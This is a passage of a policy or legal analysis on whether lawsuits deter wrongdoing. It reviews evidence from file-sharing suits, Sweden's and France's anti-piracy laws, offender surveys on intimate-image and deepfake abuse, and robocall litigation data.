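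The RIAA's suits gave users a reason to stop uploading, which they could do in a moment without giving up any music. That would explain why people offered far fewer files. The networks would have collapsed if nearly everyone had stopped, but they probably carried on because some people shared out of generosity or thought nobody would catch them. If a thousand people offer a popular song and 900 of them stop, anyone who wants it can still get it from the other hundred.

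The same reasoning limits how far the result applies to other cases. BitTorrent makes people upload while they download, so today's BitTorrent defendants can't easily get music without the risk of being sued. A vengeful former partner can't get what he wants without that risk either, because his aim is the posting itself.

The study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also has weaknesses that probably exaggerate the effect. It had no comparison group. The researchers drew their sample from the most active users, and people who are unusually active at one moment tend to be less active later, whether or not anyone threatens them. Some surely lost interest or changed computers during the year. Others may have moved to another network, which the researchers did not rule out even though they also had data from WinMX.

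A fair reading of the study is that the suits probably changed what many individuals did but had much less effect on how easily anyone could get free music. The researchers called the record mixed and treated movement to other networks as a possibility, not a finding. Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say* (2012), which reproduces long passages from the study, therefore goes too far when it concludes that the litigation failed spectacularly because users just moved elsewhere.

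### Album sales

If the lawsuits were meant to increase music sales, their effect might also show up there. In *Did the RIAA's Prosecution of Music Piracy Impact Music Sales?*, Mitchell, Scott and Brown (2018) used monthly U.S. album sales from 1994 to the mid-2010s. They adjusted for the Christmas rush and population growth, then tested whether sales moved with the number of suits the RIAA filed, the number of news stories about them, incomes, and whether Napster or LimeWire was running.

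The number of suits had no detectable effect on album sales growth, but each additional news story about them in a month was associated with growth about 3.5 percentage points lower. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the RIAA's campaign backfired because customers resented it and bought less.

The study bases a large conclusion on very little news coverage. Its database search found only 44 stories about the suits in 21 years, while album sales per person typically changed by about 20 percent from one month to the next. The RIAA published its filings only until 2006, so the count of suits misses the end of the campaign. The study also leaves out single songs, which many buyers were switching to in those years.

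More importantly, album sales are a poor measure of deterrence. Someone scared off Kazaa might buy the album, but might instead listen to the radio or copy a friend's CD. If people also used file sharing to discover music they later bought, suits that deterred it could have reduced sales. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reliable monthly figure for piracy itself.

A newer review, *Copyright Professors and Economists* (Hughes and Smith, 2024), covers 35 peer-reviewed studies of how much infringement hurts legal sales. It does not settle whether lawsuits reduce infringement, which far fewer researchers have studied.

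### Sweden's unmasking law

Sweden's law implementing IPRED, a European directive on intellectual property, took effect on April 1, 2009. It let a copyright owner with evidence against an IP address ask a court to order the internet provider to name the customer. This is very close to what an American plaintiff gets from a John Doe subpoena, so Sweden is the best available test of whether the power to identify file sharers deters them.

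Internet traffic in Sweden fell by 30 to 40 percent overnight. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform at the time, to estimate how much of the change over the following months was due to the law.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose Swedish traffic falls from 100 to 85 after the law, and traffic in the neighboring countries falls from 100 to 95 because people spend less time online in spring. Swedish traffic fell by 15 and its neighbors' by 5, so the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 10. The method removes the effect of anything that affects all the countries equally, such as the season or a recession. It assumes that, without the law, Swedish traffic would have moved as its neighbors' did.

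The law cut Swedish internet traffic by an estimated 16 percent and raised music sales by an estimated 36 percent in its first six months. Both effects almost disappeared after that.

An earlier version, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang 2010), has slightly different totals but shows the effect fading quarter by quarter. Estimates marked with an asterisk are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

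| 2009 | Internet traffic | CDs and other physical music | Digital music |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | −22.5% | +31% | +23%* |
| July to September | −14% | +23% | +83% |
| October to December | −1.5%* | +9%* | +100% |

The comparison holds up fairly well. Traffic in the three countries had moved in parallel before April. When Adermon and Liang reran the analysis as if Norway had passed the law instead, they found an effect of less than 1 percent, as expected. They found no clear effect of the actual law on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

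Internet traffic is only a proxy for piracy. Adermon and Liang had no Swedish figure for how much of it was file sharing, so they used a German estimate of about half. On that assumption, the 18 percent fall in traffic reported in the earlier version of their paper meant that piracy fell by about 37 percent. One advantage of total traffic over lists of IP addresses is that it includes at least some of the data moved by people who hide behind a VPN.

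Internet traffic is a less reliable proxy for piracy later in the year, because legal streaming services such as Spotify were growing quickly and also generate traffic. Some of the recovery in traffic may have come from former pirates listening legally, in which case the law had a more lasting effect than it appears from the traffic data. Digital sales did keep climbing. CD sales faded along with the effect on traffic, but Spotify could have been replacing CDs too.

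The law was not the only possible deterrent. On April 17, after a trial that had filled the news since February, a court convicted four people behind The Pirate Bay, a huge BitTorrent site based in Sweden. The overnight drop on April 1 came before the verdict, so the law must account for most of it. But nobody can say how much of the effect in May or June came from fear of private claims and how much came from the criminal convictions.

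Adermon and Liang think the effect faded because hardly anyone enforced the law. The Swedish justice department had expected 400 to 800 cases a year. Copyright owners brought five in the first year, according to The Local's *Anti-piracy law has little effect on internet use* (2010). Five audiobook publishers asked for a name on the day the law took effect, and in October an appeals court turned them down. By the time of the earlier version of Adermon and Liang's paper, no provider had handed over anyone's identity under the law.

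Some providers also made the law harder to enforce. Bahnhof, Alltele and Tele2 announced in April that they would destroy the logs linking IP addresses to customers, though the largest providers did not do the same. By autumn, a file sharer who was nervous in April could therefore have learned that nobody had been caught and that he could switch to a provider that kept no records.

### France's warnings

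France tried a system of escalating warnings in the same year. Under its HADOPI law, named after the agency that runs it, copyright owners report the IP addresses of file sharers to the agency, which emails each subscriber a warning. After a second offense, the agency sends a registered letter. After a third within a year, it can refer the case to a criminal court, which can cut off the subscriber's internet connection for up to a month.

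HADOPI is a public scheme in which the agency decides whom to pursue, and the copyright owner neither sues nor collects damages. It therefore can't show whether a private right of action works. It is a useful comparison because it combines a high chance of being caught with a mild penalty, the opposite of the RIAA's lawsuits. By about the end of 2013, the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings and 250,000 second warnings, but only 54 cases had led to legal action.

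*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales of songs and albums were 22 to 25 percent higher than the other countries' trends predicted. The increase was about 30 percent for rap and hip-hop, which people pirated most, 17 percent for rock and pop, and 7 percent for classical, jazz and other little-pirated music. One would expect this pattern if France's anti-piracy law had turned pirates into customers, but the differences between genres were too imprecise to be conclusive.

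French sales pulled ahead in March 2009, when the bill reached the National Assembly and the French began searching for "HADOPI" on Google. The agency sent its first warning about 18 months later, in September 2010, so the initial gain did not come from people being caught.

The record industry had an interest in this result. The four major labels supplied the sales data, one of them supplied the piracy rankings by genre, and the industry's international federation paid Danaher to present the findings and write a simplified version. The researchers disclosed all this and say they worked independently. A bigger limitation is that they measured purchases in one online store, when about 80 percent of French music sales were still physical, and never observed piracy directly.

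Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, using a survey of 2,000 French internet users that a polling company ran for them in May 2012. About 22 percent used the peer-to-peer networks that the agency monitored, and 30 percent downloaded illegally through sites that it did not monitor. On average, respondents put the chance of getting caught at 36 percent. Those who put it ten percentage points higher were only one percentage point less likely to use the monitored networks.

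People who have shared files for years without a warning will think the risk is low, so file sharing can affect perceived risk as well as the reverse. Arnold and colleagues therefore isolated the part of perceived risk that came from a misunderstanding of the law. Some respondents wrongly thought that the agency monitored file swapping on USB sticks, and these respondents overestimated the risk in general. When the researchers used only the part of perceived risk that came from this mistake, it had no significant effect on whether people shared files or how often.

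This result is weaker than it sounds because the method left wide margins of error and could have missed a moderate effect. The survey also compared French people with each other after the law was in force. If HADOPI had deterred everyone equally, the comparison would not have shown it.

The researchers found clearer signs of evasion. People with many friends who pirated thought they were less likely to be detected, and some of them switched from monitored networks to sites the agency didn't watch. Services that hide a user's IP address also became more popular after the law.

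Arnold and colleagues suggest that iTunes sales rose because of publicity about legal ways to buy music. Danaher and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, because the agency's education campaign did not start until 2010, long after sales had risen. Even without an official campaign, months of arguments about piracy in the French press may still have led people to try iTunes without frightening them much.

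The law scholar Rebecca Giblin (2014) reviewed warning schemes like this one around the world and, according to the copyright-policy site infojustice, found little to no evidence that they work. Arnold and colleagues later argued, in *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy*, that a higher chance of detection can even increase piracy under a scheme of strikes. Their earlier paper describes one reason, which is that someone who expects to lose access soon has a reason to download more now. In their later model, only a heavier penalty is certain to deter piracy. Research on crime, by contrast, usually finds that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, but those studies rarely concern punishments that come only after two warnings.

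### Why the effects faded

Threats against file sharers seem to work mostly when they are in the news. The Swedish drop came on the day the law took effect, before anyone had used it. French sales rose during a parliamentary debate. In the United States, Mitchell and colleagues found that album sales tracked press stories rather than the number of suits, although that evidence is shaky. Coverage of the American suits moved from the front pages to the back pages and then mostly stopped, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, while the RIAA kept suing.

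The simplest explanation is that people overestimate a new danger at first and then correct themselves. A student who hears about lawsuits on the evening news may stop sharing for a few months, then start again if nothing happens to him or anyone he knows. The music companies could not repeat the shock of the first lawsuits.

France may be an exception. The gap in iTunes sales seemed to narrow toward the end of the two years that Danaher and colleagues studied, but they could not rule out that it had stayed the same. If it did last, the millions of warnings may have kept the threat believable. Or people who got used to buying songs on iTunes may just have kept buying them, as Swedes seem to have done with streaming.

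Adermon and Liang suggest that actual convictions might have restored the Swedish effect. There is some reason for doubt, since file sharing in the United States grew during the five years that RIAA was suing people. But Sweden's government had expected a higher rate of lawsuits than either country reached. It planned for 400 to 800 cases a year in a country of about 9 million people, or roughly 4 to 9 per 100,000 inhabitants. RIAA's 7,000 a year came to a little over 2 per 100,000 Americans.

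## Surveys of file sharers and of people who share intimate images

Traffic and sales figures cannot show whether a particular person stopped sharing files because he feared a lawsuit, lost interest or found a better source of music. While the record industry was suing file sharers, several pollsters asked people why they had stopped. Researchers have since questioned people who admit to sharing sexual images without consent, and one team asked what might have stopped them. These self-reports still need to be checked against other evidence.

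### File sharers during the lawsuits

Pew Research Center's *The RIAA lawsuits against online music file sharers* describes a phone survey of 1,358 internet users that began in November 2003, about ten weeks after the first suits. In it, 14 percent said they downloaded music, down from 29 percent that spring, which implied a fall from about 35 million downloaders to 18 million. Of those who still downloaded or shared files, a fifth said they did so less often because of the suits.

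Some of these people were probably lying, since few would willingly tell a stranger on the phone that they were doing something the record companies were suing people for. Journalists suspected this at the time, and beSpacific's *Lawsuits Stem the Tide of Music Downloading* lists the headline "In Survey, Fewer Are Sharing Files (or Admitting It)". Reported file sharing fell by half, but comScore's consumer panel showed only 15 percent fewer Kazaa users than a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and people could run Kazaa for things other than music, but it suggests that the suits changed some answers more than they changed behavior.

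By February 2004, 14 percent of internet users had once downloaded music but had since stopped, according to Pew Research Center. A third of them, nearly 6 million people, said they had stopped because of the suits. That estimate comes from only about 64 interviews. The questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *February 2004 Pew Internet Tracking Survey* (2004) also shows that the question began by reminding people that the RIAA was taking legal action, which made the suits an easy answer. In the same survey, the number of people who said they still downloaded music had already risen back to 23 million.

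A year later Pew asked former downloaders to choose their main reason for stopping from a list. This time 26 percent said they were afraid of getting into trouble or had heard about the lawsuits. Viruses and other computer problems accounted for 15 percent, 13 percent found downloading too slow, and only 10 percent had decided it was wrong. Michael Bachmann, who reports these figures in *Lesson Spurned?*, warns against generalizing from them because only 142 people answered.

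Bachmann's main contribution was to separate two activities that other researchers had treated as one. He compared Pew's surveys from spring 2003, late 2003 and early 2005:

| Share of internet users who | Spring 2003 | Late 2003 | Early 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download music | 29% | 14.5% | 22% |
| Share files from their own computer | 21% | about 21% | 24% |

He concluded that the suits had reduced music downloading for a while but had little effect on other file sharing, because people knew that the record companies cared only about music.

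This is hard to reconcile with the RIAA's choice of targets. It sued uploaders, so sharing should have fallen first, as it did among the heavy Kazaa users whom Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked. The wording of the survey question is a more likely explanation. Pew asked about sharing any files, "such as music, video or picture files", so someone who sent holiday photos to a cousin could truthfully say yes. Bachmann acknowledges that the surveys did not separate legal from illegal files.

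The same flaw affects the rebound in downloading from 14.5 to 22 percent. By early 2005, 10 percent of internet users had bought or downloaded music from a legal service such as iTunes, nearly as many as the 12 percent who had used a file-sharing network. Some of the increase must therefore have been legal downloading. The traffic counts are better evidence that the deterrent effect wore off.

The surveys are more useful for showing who responded to the threat of lawsuits. Among people with three years or less of internet experience, the proportion sharing files fell from 17 to 12 percent during 2003, while it rose from 20 to 27 percent among those with seven years or more. NPD found a similar split between light and heavy users in its panel of 40,000 consumers. *RIAA's Subpoena Strategy is Chilling Downloads* (Joyce, 2003) reports that the number of households acquiring music files fell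 by 28 percent between April and June 2003, but the number of files fell by only 23 percent because the average for those who continued rose from 59 files a month to 63.

That rise doesn't mean anyone downloaded more, since the average goes up automatically when light users leave. Much of the drop came before the RIAA's announcement. Still, NPD thought the industry's legal efforts had affected light downloaders most, and it estimated that 5 or 6 percent of file traders accounted for about half of all files. A threat that scares off casual users can therefore stop many offenders but a much smaller share of the copying.

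In Comscore's *One in Seven Internet Users Say They No Longer Download Music Files* (2004), Mary Madden of Pew described a segment of experienced users who were leaving the most closely monitored networks for other sources.

### What people who shared intimate images say would have stopped them

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American advocacy group, asked offenders directly about deterrence in its *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration*. Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017) recruited 3,044 adults through Facebook advertisements, with quotas for each state. They caution that the sample does not represent American adults in general, and 39 percent of respondents were college students.

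Of the 3,044 people surveyed, 159 (5.2 percent) said they had knowingly shared a sexually explicit image of someone without that person's consent. Seventy-nine percent of them said they were just sharing it with friends and did not intend to hurt anyone. Twelve percent said they were upset with the person or wanted to do harm, and nobody admitted to extortion or to making money. Most had sent the image by text message or shown it in person, and only 17 had used a website.

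Most people in this survey shared the picture with friends, who knew who had sent it, so they are unlike the anonymous posters who make John Doe suits necessary. The obstacle to a lawsuit would be that the victim never learns the picture was shared.

Holcomb (2021), in *The Role of Torts in the Fight Against Nonconsensual Pornography*, uses the 79 percent figure to argue that criminal statutes requiring an intent to cause distress miss most offenders. She gives the case of Madison Conradis, whom an anonymous man harassed for years with photographs from an old modeling session. In Holcomb's view, Florida's statute did not cover him because he claimed to want only entertainment and sexual arousal. A jury might still have found that he intended to cause distress, since he also threatened to send the pictures to Conradis's family. The federal civil claim avoids this problem because it does not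 require intent to harm.

Eaton and colleagues asked the 159 what might have stopped them, and let them choose any number of answers from a list of 13.

| What might have stopped them | People | Share of the 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Having to register as a sex offender | 96 | 60% |
| Possible prison | 88 | 55% |
| Its being a federal felony | 82 | 52% |
| Its being a felony in their state | 81 | 51% |
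| **A possible lawsuit** | **74** | **47%** |
| Its being a minor federal offense | 73 | 46% |
| A possible fine | 72 | 45% |
| Its being a minor offense in their state | 71 | 45% |
| Taking more time to think | 66 | 42% |
| Knowing how much it would hurt the person | 64 | 40% |
| Having to give their full name with the image | 50 | 31% |
| Nothing | 20 | 13% |
| The person doing what they wanted | 4 | 3% |

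The threat of a lawsuit ranked fifth, 22 people behind sex-offender registration and 14 behind prison. It differed from a fine or a misdemeanor by only one to three people, which means nothing in a sample this small.

Mary Anne Franks, a co-founder of the Initiative, told a panel that perpetrators had "almost universally" said the thought of going to jail would have stopped them, according to Illusion of More's *Professor Citron Proposes Civil Remedies for Violations of Intimate Privacy*. If she meant this survey, the table does not support her, because 45 percent of the offenders did not choose prison, and registration ranked above it. She may have meant criminal penalties in general, and some people will have chosen a felony but not prison. But 20 of the 159 said that nothing would have stopped them, so at most 139 (87 percent) could consistently have chosen any criminal penalty.

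The survey's wording probably helped registration rank first. Respondents considered what they would have done if they knew they *had to* register, but the survey described prison and lawsuits only as things that *could* happen.

The tie with a misdemeanor is fairly favorable to the view that private suits deter. But the totals don't show how many people chose a lawsuit and none of the criminal penalties. Respondents ticked about five boxes on average, so many of the 74 who chose a lawsuit probably chose prison too. For them, a civil claim might add very little deterrence in a state that already prosecutes the offense.

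Answers to a hypothetical question may also be self-serving, since someone who has just admitted to sharing a nude picture can save face by saying he would have stopped had he known the law. Respondents were not asked how likely or how large a lawsuit would have to be to stop them. Nagin's review gives another reason for caution, because young people who came to expect more jail time did not clearly offend less.

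### People who make and view sexual deepfakes

Newer surveys cover fabricated images. Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). Of these, 1.8 percent admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake video of someone. Only 28 percent knew even a little about such videos before the survey. Respondents thought making and sharing them deserved criminal punishment more than viewing them did.

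Umbach and colleagues found that people in countries with specific legislation still reported offenses, but this does not establish their conclusion that the laws are inadequate to deter. A law can prevent half of all offenses and still leave many for a survey to find. The survey question also covered everything respondents had done since turning 18, including acts that predate the law.

Belgium, which had no such law, had the lowest rate, at 0.3 percent, while Australia, which had both criminal and civil laws, had a rate of 2.4 percent. This difference doesn't show that the laws cause deepfakes, because legislators may act sooner where the problem is worse. The numbers are also small, since 0.3 percent of a national sample of about 1,600 is about five people.

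A later survey by some of the same researchers covered 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, 3.2 percent admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. The most common reasons for making them were to experiment with the technology and to show off, and the most common reason for sharing them was fun. But 22 percent of those who made them and 26 percent of those who shared them said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Malice was far rarer in the 2017 survey, so deepfake makers may be harder to stop than people who forward a picture to friends. Eighteen percent of the whole sample had deliberately viewed such images, which a civil claim against whoever discloses an image does not cover.

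For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten Australians who had made and shared sexual deepfakes. Most played down the harm. One had printed images of his friends on T-shirts, and another called his pictures of a former partner art. None of the ten had faced legal sanction. Three of the 15 victims in the study went to the police, who did nothing.

A man who wanted revenge on an unfaithful partner put fake images of the partner on dating apps. He used only photographs that nobody could trace back to him. The risk of being identified evidently made him more careful but did not stop him, much as the lawsuits drove some file sharers to other networks.

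### The offenders missing from the surveys

Men like him seldom appear in surveys. People who run abusive websites or live abroad are unlikely to answer a Facebook advertisement about nude images, and those who do answer may leave out the worst things they did. *Dark Triad Traits, Sex, and Social Desirability*, a 2025 study of British students, acknowledges that people may answer dishonestly even in anonymous surveys. Flynn and colleagues think that a criminal law then before the Australian parliament may have made people less willing to talk. Fear of the law can therefore reduce confessions whether or not it reduces offenses.

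Researchers have also surveyed victims far more often than offenders. The review *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse* (2026) covers 30 studies of image-based abuse; 14 measured only victims' experiences, and three measured only perpetration. Most of the evidence on deterring these offenders therefore comes from small groups of the more cooperative ones.

### Penalties that nobody hears about

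Casual offenders in both fields seem to see little wrong in what they do. Few former downloaders quit because they thought downloading was wrong, and most people who shared intimate images meant no harm. They may still object to the same act when someone else does it. In all ten countries that Umbach and colleagues surveyed, the typical respondent strongly disagreed that people shouldn't get upset about a fake sexual video of themselves. Several of the Australian interviewees could see how a deepfake might hurt someone but thought their own was a joke.

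File sharers at least heard about the lawsuits on the news. In a British survey from April 2025, only 14 percent of respondents knew of the current law on deepfakes, according to Police Professional's *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes*, although sharing a sexual deepfake was already a crime in England and Wales. The technology news site DIGIT reports that 13 percent of respondents thought it should be legally and morally acceptable to make an intimate deepfake of someone and share it after an argument.

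If 14 percent of potential offenders knew they could face a lawsuit, and knowing it stopped 47 percent of them (the share who chose it in the 2017 survey), the law would prevent about 7 offenses in every 100 (0.14 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07). If half knew, it would prevent about 23. Larger awards would not deter people who have never heard of the law. The 14 percent is a British figure about criminal law, and the 47 percent relies on offenders' own accounts, so the calculation shows only how much deterrence depends on awareness.

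The record companies announced their suits so that file sharers would hear about them, but a woman who sues over an intimate image usually wants, with good reason, to avoid the publicity that would make her case a warning to others.

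## Court records of who is sued over robocalls and file sharing

People who receive unwanted calls and a company that makes adult films have no reason to avoid publicity, and together they file thousands of federal suits a year. The filings are public, and they show which wrongdoers run a real risk of being sued and which run almost none, though they can't show what the suits deterred.

### How many robocall suits there are

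Federal suits under the TCPA, the robocall statute, rose from 14 in 2007 to 4,392 in 2017, then fell by more than half by 2023. Part of the rise came from suits moving from state to federal court. Until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in 2012, most federal appeals courts held that private TCPA claims belonged in state court.

Counts of TCPA suits for 2025 seem to contradict each other. CompliancePoint's *TCPA Litigation Trends 2025* (2026), from a firm that sells compliance services to telemarketers, reports 2,628 suits, up 60 percent in a year. The law firm Goodwin's *Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) and Mini-TCPAs* (2026) reports 2,588 suits through November, down 0.4 percent, using figures from WebRecon, a company that tracks consumer lawsuits. Shipkevich PLLC's *December 2025 Litigation Update* gives WebRecon's full-year total as 2,810.

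| TCPA suits | CompliancePoint | WebRecon |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,506 | about 1,670 |
| 2024 | 1,641 | 2,788 |
| 2025 | 2,628 | 2,810 |
| Change from 2024 to 2025 | +60.1% | +0.8% |

The two companies roughly agree on 2023 and 2025 but differ by more than 1,100 suits on 2024, and nearly all of that gap seems to come from November 2024. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *October 2025 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2025) reports that WebRecon's count through October was 56.6 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *November 2025 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2025) puts 2025 slightly behind 2024 through November, even though November 2025 had an ordinary total of 224 suits. These figures imply that WebRecon counted about 1,510 suits in the first ten months of 2024 and about 2,600 in the first eleven, which leaves nearly 1,100 for November alone.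 From January to August 2024, the monthly figure never went above 200, according to TCPAWorld's *WOAH!* (2025).

With November excluded from both years, WebRecon's count grows by about 52 percent, close to CompliancePoint's 60 percent. Suits therefore probably rose by half or more in 2025, apart from that month. The published figures don't explain what happened in November 2024. TCPAWorld's *TCPA CLASS ACTION FILINGS EXPLODE* (2025) reports that 95.5 percent of that month's suits were class actions, so someone may have filed a huge batch of near-identical complaints that CompliancePoint left out. An error in WebRecon's data could also explain the difference.

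Whichever count is right, there are very few suits relative to the number of calls. A reader of TCPAWorld, a blog by lawyers who defend companies in these cases, compared the 2,788 suits with 52.8 billion robocalls and got one suit for every 19 million calls. That ratio somewhat understates the chance that a call will be part of a suit, since a single class action can cover a million calls.

### Class actions and serial plaintiffs

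Plaintiffs filed 76.4 percent of the 2025 TCPA suits as class actions, compared with 1.3 percent of suits under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to TCPAWorld's *NUMBERS DON'T LIE* (2025). Credit-reporting plaintiffs who win can recover their legal fees, while TCPA plaintiffs need a class to make a case worth a lawyer's time. A judge still has to certify the class, but the possibility of certification gives the defendant a reason to settle first.

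Many plaintiffs sue repeatedly. CompliancePoint calls anyone who files more than one TCPA suit in a year a serial plaintiff. In 2025, 397 serial plaintiffs, about a quarter of all plaintiffs, brought 54 percent of the cases, an average of 3.6 each. One man filed 52.

A thousand robocall suits deter about as well whether they come from a thousand plaintiffs or from three hundred, though businesses complain about people who sue repeatedly. Most people who get an illegal call hang up and forget it, so a law that depends on private suits needs some people who keep records of their calls and know how much they can recover for a violation.

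Relying on so few people makes the law easier to evade. CompliancePoint advises telemarketers to check their call lists against lists of professional plaintiffs and leave those people out. A business that follows only this advice can go on making unlawful calls to everyone else. Leaving out every serial plaintiff could in theory avoid half of all suits, but a list drawn up in December 2024 could have included at most 120 of the 397 serial plaintiffs of 2025, because the other 277 filed their first TCPA case that year. So a business that breaks the rules on a large scale can't reliably tell in advance who will sue.

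The lawyers are even more concentrated than the plaintiffs. One practice, listed under the lawyer Gerald Lane, filed no TCPA cases in 2023, 45 in 2024 and 530 in 2025, with almost all of the 2025 cases in California. That practice accounts for about half of the national increase in CompliancePoint's count. Illegal calls surely did not rise and fall with one lawyer's workload, so the number of suits in a given year is a better measure of how many lawyers have taken up this kind of case than of how many people are breaking the law.

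### The businesses they sue

Banks, lenders and other financial companies were the defendants in 39 percent of the 2025 cases. Retailers accounted for 17 percent and insurers for 8 percent. Cases against retailers grew fastest, from 128 in 2024 to 453 in 2025.

CompliancePoint also found 80 defendants that plaintiffs sued every year from 2023 to 2025. Thirty-nine were in financial services and 17 in insurance. The repeat suits may mean that specific deterrence failed and the first suit did not stop the conduct, but they have other possible explanations. A national bank that contacts tens of millions of people will make some mistakes every year, however careful it is. Plaintiffs have four years to sue, so a suit in 2025 may concern calls from before the 2023 suit. Lawyers may also return to companies that have already paid. CompliancePoint leans toward this last explanation, which it calls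 a "blood in water" effect.

### The dispute over whom the suits reach

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argues that TCPA suits punish the wrong people. In *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts*, his June 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Stephen Waguespack said that plaintiffs have little reason to pursue criminals overseas, who are unlikely to pay, so they sue well-known companies instead. According to the Chamber's research, ten law firms filed more than half of each year's suits from 2020 to 2023.

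His examples include a ride-share company that texted a driver about his expired license, a housing charity sued by a man who had filed 11 TCPA cases in one federal district in a single year, and the city of Albuquerque, which a resident sued over invitations to remote town halls during the pandemic. Albuquerque won, so its case shows that a weak claim can cost a defendant money, but not that courts reward such claims.

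Waguespack also pointed to a Florida law firm where two junior lawyers filed 100 suits in about four months over marketing texts sent during "quiet hours", before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. These cases are easy to bring, since the customer's phone shows who sent the text and when. It was unclear whether the texts were illegal. In March 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the detailed rules, asked for comments on whether quiet hours apply to people who have agreed in writing to receive texts. According to Goodwin, it had not decided by the end of the year.

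Settlements and judgments can be very large. One case over advertisements produced a $35 million settlement fund for 1,237,296 people, or about $28 each before legal fees. A federal judge in California entered a $267 million judgment against the company Rash Curtis.

Consumer advocates, including the National Consumer Law Center, and the lawyers who bring these cases respond that many unwanted calls come from real companies, and that lawsuits do discipline them. Someone who gets six calls a week about a stranger's debt, for example, is hearing from a business that can be found and made to pay damages.

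The Chamber's own argument, if true, means the suits deter lawful businesses quite strongly, which supports the other side. Waguespack warned that businesses may stop sending messages altogether because an honest mistake could ruin them, and that customers would then miss flight changes and school alerts. That leaves the two sides disagreeing mostly about whether people wanted the messages that stop. Court records can't settle that, because unsent messages don't lead to lawsuits.

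Both sides also agree that consumers' lawsuits rarely reach fraudulent callers. Companies whose names the callers misuse have done better. The hotel chain Marriott brought a trademark suit over more than 66 million robocalls that used its name between 2018 and 2022. It obtained judgments, settlements or consent orders against all six American defendants, and $8 million judgments against two foreign ones. DIRECTV won $8 million in two similar suits. So a determined large company with a brand to protect can find some of these callers. Waguespack did not say how much of the money Marriott or DIRECTV collected.

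### Waller's study and the junk faxes

In *The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*, the fullest academic study of the question, Waller, Heidtke and Stewart (2014) concluded that the threat of a class action had deterred legitimate companies, but that offshore, untraceable and judgment-proof callers had little to fear. The evidence for the deterrent effect is thin. It comes mainly from interviews with lawyers, many of them anonymous, who said that class actions had made businesses more aware of the law and more likely to follow it. Money left over from a class settlement under the Act paid for the study, which may have biased it in favor of class actions.

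There is better evidence that ordinary telemarketers respond to a clear rule. The National Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003, and a survey less than a year later found that telemarketing calls to people who signed up had fallen from 30 a month to 6. Fear of private suits probably explains some of the drop, since people can sue over repeated calls to a registered number. But federal agencies also enforce the registry, and many companies would have complied with a simple and popular rule anyway.

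Junk faxes are weaker evidence that private suits deter misuse. The 1991 statute banned unsolicited fax advertisements and let recipients sue for $500 each, on the same terms as for robocalls. In 2002 a group of plaintiffs sued Fax.com, which sent advertisements for other businesses, for $2.2 trillion. Complaints to the FCC still rose from 2,200 in 2000 to more than 47,000 in 2005. That year the FCC issued only 23 citations, which are formal warnings.

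The FCC then stepped up enforcement, issuing 738 citations and proposing 78 fines between 2006 and 2008, compared with 20 fines in all the other years since the law took effect. Complaints fell during this period and just after it. Waller and colleagues credit the FCC, and note that state attorneys general had sued some of the biggest senders years earlier without any similar drop. They suggest that a few companies sent most of the faxes. Fax.com advertised a database of more than 30 million numbers, so stopping a handful of firms could noticeably reduce complaints.

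They also caution that correlation is not causation, and there are at least two other explanations for the drop. Fax machines were going out of use, and in 2005 Congress added an exception to the statute for faxes to existing customers, which may have given some recipients less to complain about. Private suits alone had not stopped junk faxes, since the private right of action was in force throughout the five years when complaints multiplied twentyfold.

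Waller and colleagues drew conclusions that match the theory of judgment-proof defendants. They wanted to keep the private right of action and its $500 award, but saw little use in raising the award because deliberate violators would ignore a larger one too. They proposed more government enforcement against those callers. They also suggested requiring anyone who wanted to change the number shown on a recipient's screen to post a bond, which the caller would lose for breaking the law. Because the money would be posted in advance, it could be collected even if the caller had vanished.

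### Court rulings that took claims away

In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a man sued Facebook over texts warning him about logins to an account, although he had no account. The Supreme Court held that equipment counts as an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Businesses usually text from a stored list of customers, so the decision removed a common claim against them.

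Filings fell temporarily. The Chamber's Institute for Legal Reform's *Expanding Litigation Pathways* (2024) describes how plaintiffs' lawyers adjusted. They argued over what a device had the capacity to do, switched to parts of the statute that do not mention autodialers, and sued under similar state laws. States have since given plaintiffs more opportunities to sue. For example, a Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows up to $5,000 per violation and protects people who sue repeatedly.

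On July 14, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, went further. It held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that the private right to sue over repeated calls that break the do-not-call rules does not cover text messages. That part of the statute refers to a "telephone call", and the judges reasoned that in 1991 telephones carried only sound. NCLC's *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment*, a guide for consumer lawyers, calls the distinction spurious because the same statute lets people sue over messages to pagers, which never carried a voice.

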